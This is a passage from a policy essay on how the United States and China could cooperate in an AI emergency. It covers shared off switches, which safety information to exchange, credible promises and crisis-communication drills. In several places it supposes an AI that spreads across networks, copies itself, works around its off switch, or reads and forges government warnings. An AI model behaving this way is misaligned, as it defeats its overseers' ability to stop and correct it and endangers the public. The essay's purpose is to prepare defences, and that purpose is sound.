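In an emergency, a government would need the engineers who run the models and the specialists who clean up after cyberattacks. A professor who helped draft a statement in Beijing may not know how a particular company's agents store their passwords. If Ding is right that complex safety technology passes only between people with working relationships, engineers from both sides would need to have solved smaller problems together first. They could start with an old incident that both sides have already fixed.

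One objection is that such contacts would leak capabilities. According to Chow, former American officials saw this as an argument for the talks, expecting discussions of AI safety to give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it would also support any Chinese security official who wants to cancel the meetings. The FSB raised much the same objection to American visitors to Russia's closed cities.

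Revealing information to a rival is easier to tolerate if both sides do it and the subjects are narrow. The leading country would still lose more, since it has more to reveal. Bessent said in May that he did not think there would be AI talks with China if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He apparently saw the American lead as a reason to talk, because it would let the United States spread its own practices. A government focused on protecting its lead might see it as a reason not to talk.

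### A permissive action link for AI

The electronic lock on a nuclear warhead, called a permissive action link, is unusual among military technologies because each side benefits if the other has it. The lock makes an unauthorised launch less likely without making the weapon more powerful. Following RAND's comparison, a "permissive action link for AI" would be a safety technology that a government wants even its rival to use.

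Requiring two authorised people to approve any copying of a model's weights makes theft and escape harder without making the model more capable. A reliable way to cut an agent off from the internet would also improve security without adding capability.

Sharing methods that make a model obey its operators with a rival is more doubtful, because an obedient model is also more useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them motivated by safety, published a way to train AI systems from people's judgements of their behaviour. Developers later used it to turn language models into popular chatbots. If a government taught its rival to control AI agents better, the rival might use more of them, including in its army.

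Anyone deciding whether to share an AI safety method with a rival has to weigh the reduced risk of disaster against the military or commercial advantage the rival would gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster in the rival's AI programme would do the sharer 100 units of harm, and that the method lowers the chance of one by two percentage points. Sharing then prevents 2 units of expected harm, so the sharer should do it if the rival's advantage would do only 1 unit of harm. But suppose the rival feels safer and starts using riskier systems, so that the chance of disaster falls by only half a point. Sharing then prevents only 0.5 units of expected harm, and the sharer should keep the method to itself.

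Unlike a warhead, an AI might try to keep running by finding ways around its off switch, so the two sides would need to keep testing the switch and exchanging the results. A switch supplied by a rival would also raise Pakistan's old fear that the supplier could use it. Sharing the design and letting each country build its own would reduce that danger.

Publishing the design of safety software would further reduce rivals' suspicion of it. In 1997 the American standards agency invited cryptographers from around the world to propose a new encryption method and try to break one another's proposals. A Belgian design won, and users everywhere could check it. The same agency later withdrew a method for generating random numbers, after documents leaked in 2013 suggested that American intelligence had weakened it. Rivals will remember that withdrawal when an American agency offers them safety software.

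### What rivals could share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines which research rivals could most safely do together. It considers whether cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information or give a rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. It suggests that two areas may be suitable: ways to verify what another country is doing with AI, and shared protocols for matters such as handling incidents.

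That analysis is about research in ordinary times. In an emergency, the same concerns apply to each message, and some messages reveal far more than others.

| Information | Example | How it helps the rival stay safe | What else it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs of a spreading system | The files and internet addresses that the AI uses | The rival can find and disconnect copies | That the AI exists and roughly how well it can hack |
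| Containment advice | Which software to repair and which passwords to cancel | The rival can slow the AI down | Software flaws that other attackers could use |
| Test methods | A procedure for checking whether a model tries to copy itself | The rival can look for the same fault in its own models | Which abilities worry the sender, and exercises that could train a model to do the same thing |
| Model internals | The weights or the training method | The rival's experts can study the cause | Much of the technology itself |

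When an AI is spreading, the rival needs little more than warning signs and containment advice. The advice needs some care because it can reveal a software flaw, and a flaw that lets the AI into a hospital's computers would also let in the rival's hackers. The sender should alert the software's maker when it sends the advice, even if the repair is not ready. Waiting for a perfect repair would keep the flaw hidden from the rival but leave the AI free to use it.

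Test methods are more useful when the problem is a fault that both countries' models may share. Bessent also expected the two governments to exchange these first. A test of whether a model follows instructions when there is no sign that it is being monitored seems fairly safe to share. A test of realistic cyberattacks is riskier, because a developer could use it to train a hacking model.

Governments should almost never need to share model internals. The exception might be when neither country can stop a system, its developer has run out of ideas, and the rival's experts might have better ones. The rival's help would then probably be worth much more than keeping the internals secret.

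### A promise the rival could believe

Telling a rival that the country's best AI project has stopped requires much more trust than sending it the address of an infected computer, and American officials have given Beijing little reason for that trust. Bessent warned in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026). After the Shenzhen summit, he said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official deciding whether to admit a failure would take those remarks as a sign of how Washington would use the news.

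The two governments could still make narrower promises. WSSX, the 1994 warhead agreement, limited who could see sensitive information and what they could use it for. In an AI agreement, each government could promise to use a warning only to contain the incident, not to publish it without permission, and not to attack the other side's data centres while the two are working together. The sender would notice if its rival published the warning or bombed a data centre, but it would have much more trouble detecting a secret decision to spend more on AI. A promise not to race ahead would therefore give little assurance without some way to check it.

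A good deal of evidence supports the objection that promises lapse in a crisis. In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to steal each other's trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. Three years later, a senior American intelligence official said that China was well outside the agreement. In February 2023 the two countries had a working telephone line, but according to the Pentagon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

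Current US-China relations are not very secure either. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) say that new American limits on AI chips, an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington could all strain the truce. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days after the Commerce Department announced the chip limits, which suggests that the two governments can keep AI safety somewhat separate from their rivalry, at least while both want to.

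American public opinion may help protect the talks. In a YouGov poll that NTI commissioned with the advocacy group ReThink Media, 85 per cent of registered voters supported working with China to reduce AI risks. But support for cooperation in general could fall quickly after an attack, particularly if voters blamed China for it.

A warning channel can work despite some mistrust, because a government whose AI is already attacking a rival has its own reasons to warn that rival. The government needs a promise only for the more revealing disclosures that might follow.

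### Hours instead of years

A spreading AI might leave governments only a few hours to respond, and no agreement will build trust that fast. Governments can finish the slow work beforehand and leave only a few decisions for the emergency.

Officials can agree in advance on what counts as an incident and draft the first message in both languages, with blanks for the details. It might say that an AI is acting without authorisation, list the networks it has entered, and report what its developer has shut down. A duty officer should have permission to send the message without the president's approval and correct it later. A president who must approve it will also want to know whose fault the incident was, which could delay it. False alarms would make the rival less attentive, so the first message should state whether the incident is suspected or confirmed.

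The two sides also have to practise communicating. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis begins. A monthly exercise with an invented incident would show whether someone answers, whether the translation makes sense and whether the message reaches an engineer who can disconnect a computer. It would reveal almost nothing about either country's models. Each side would also gain a record of how the other behaves when little is at stake, though that record would not show how the other will behave in a real emergency.

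Unlike a nuclear accident, an AI that can break into government networks might be able to read the warnings, block them or send false ones. Officials would therefore need equipment that does not depend on ordinary networks. They would also need to confirm each message by a method an AI could not imitate, such as codes exchanged in person before the emergency.
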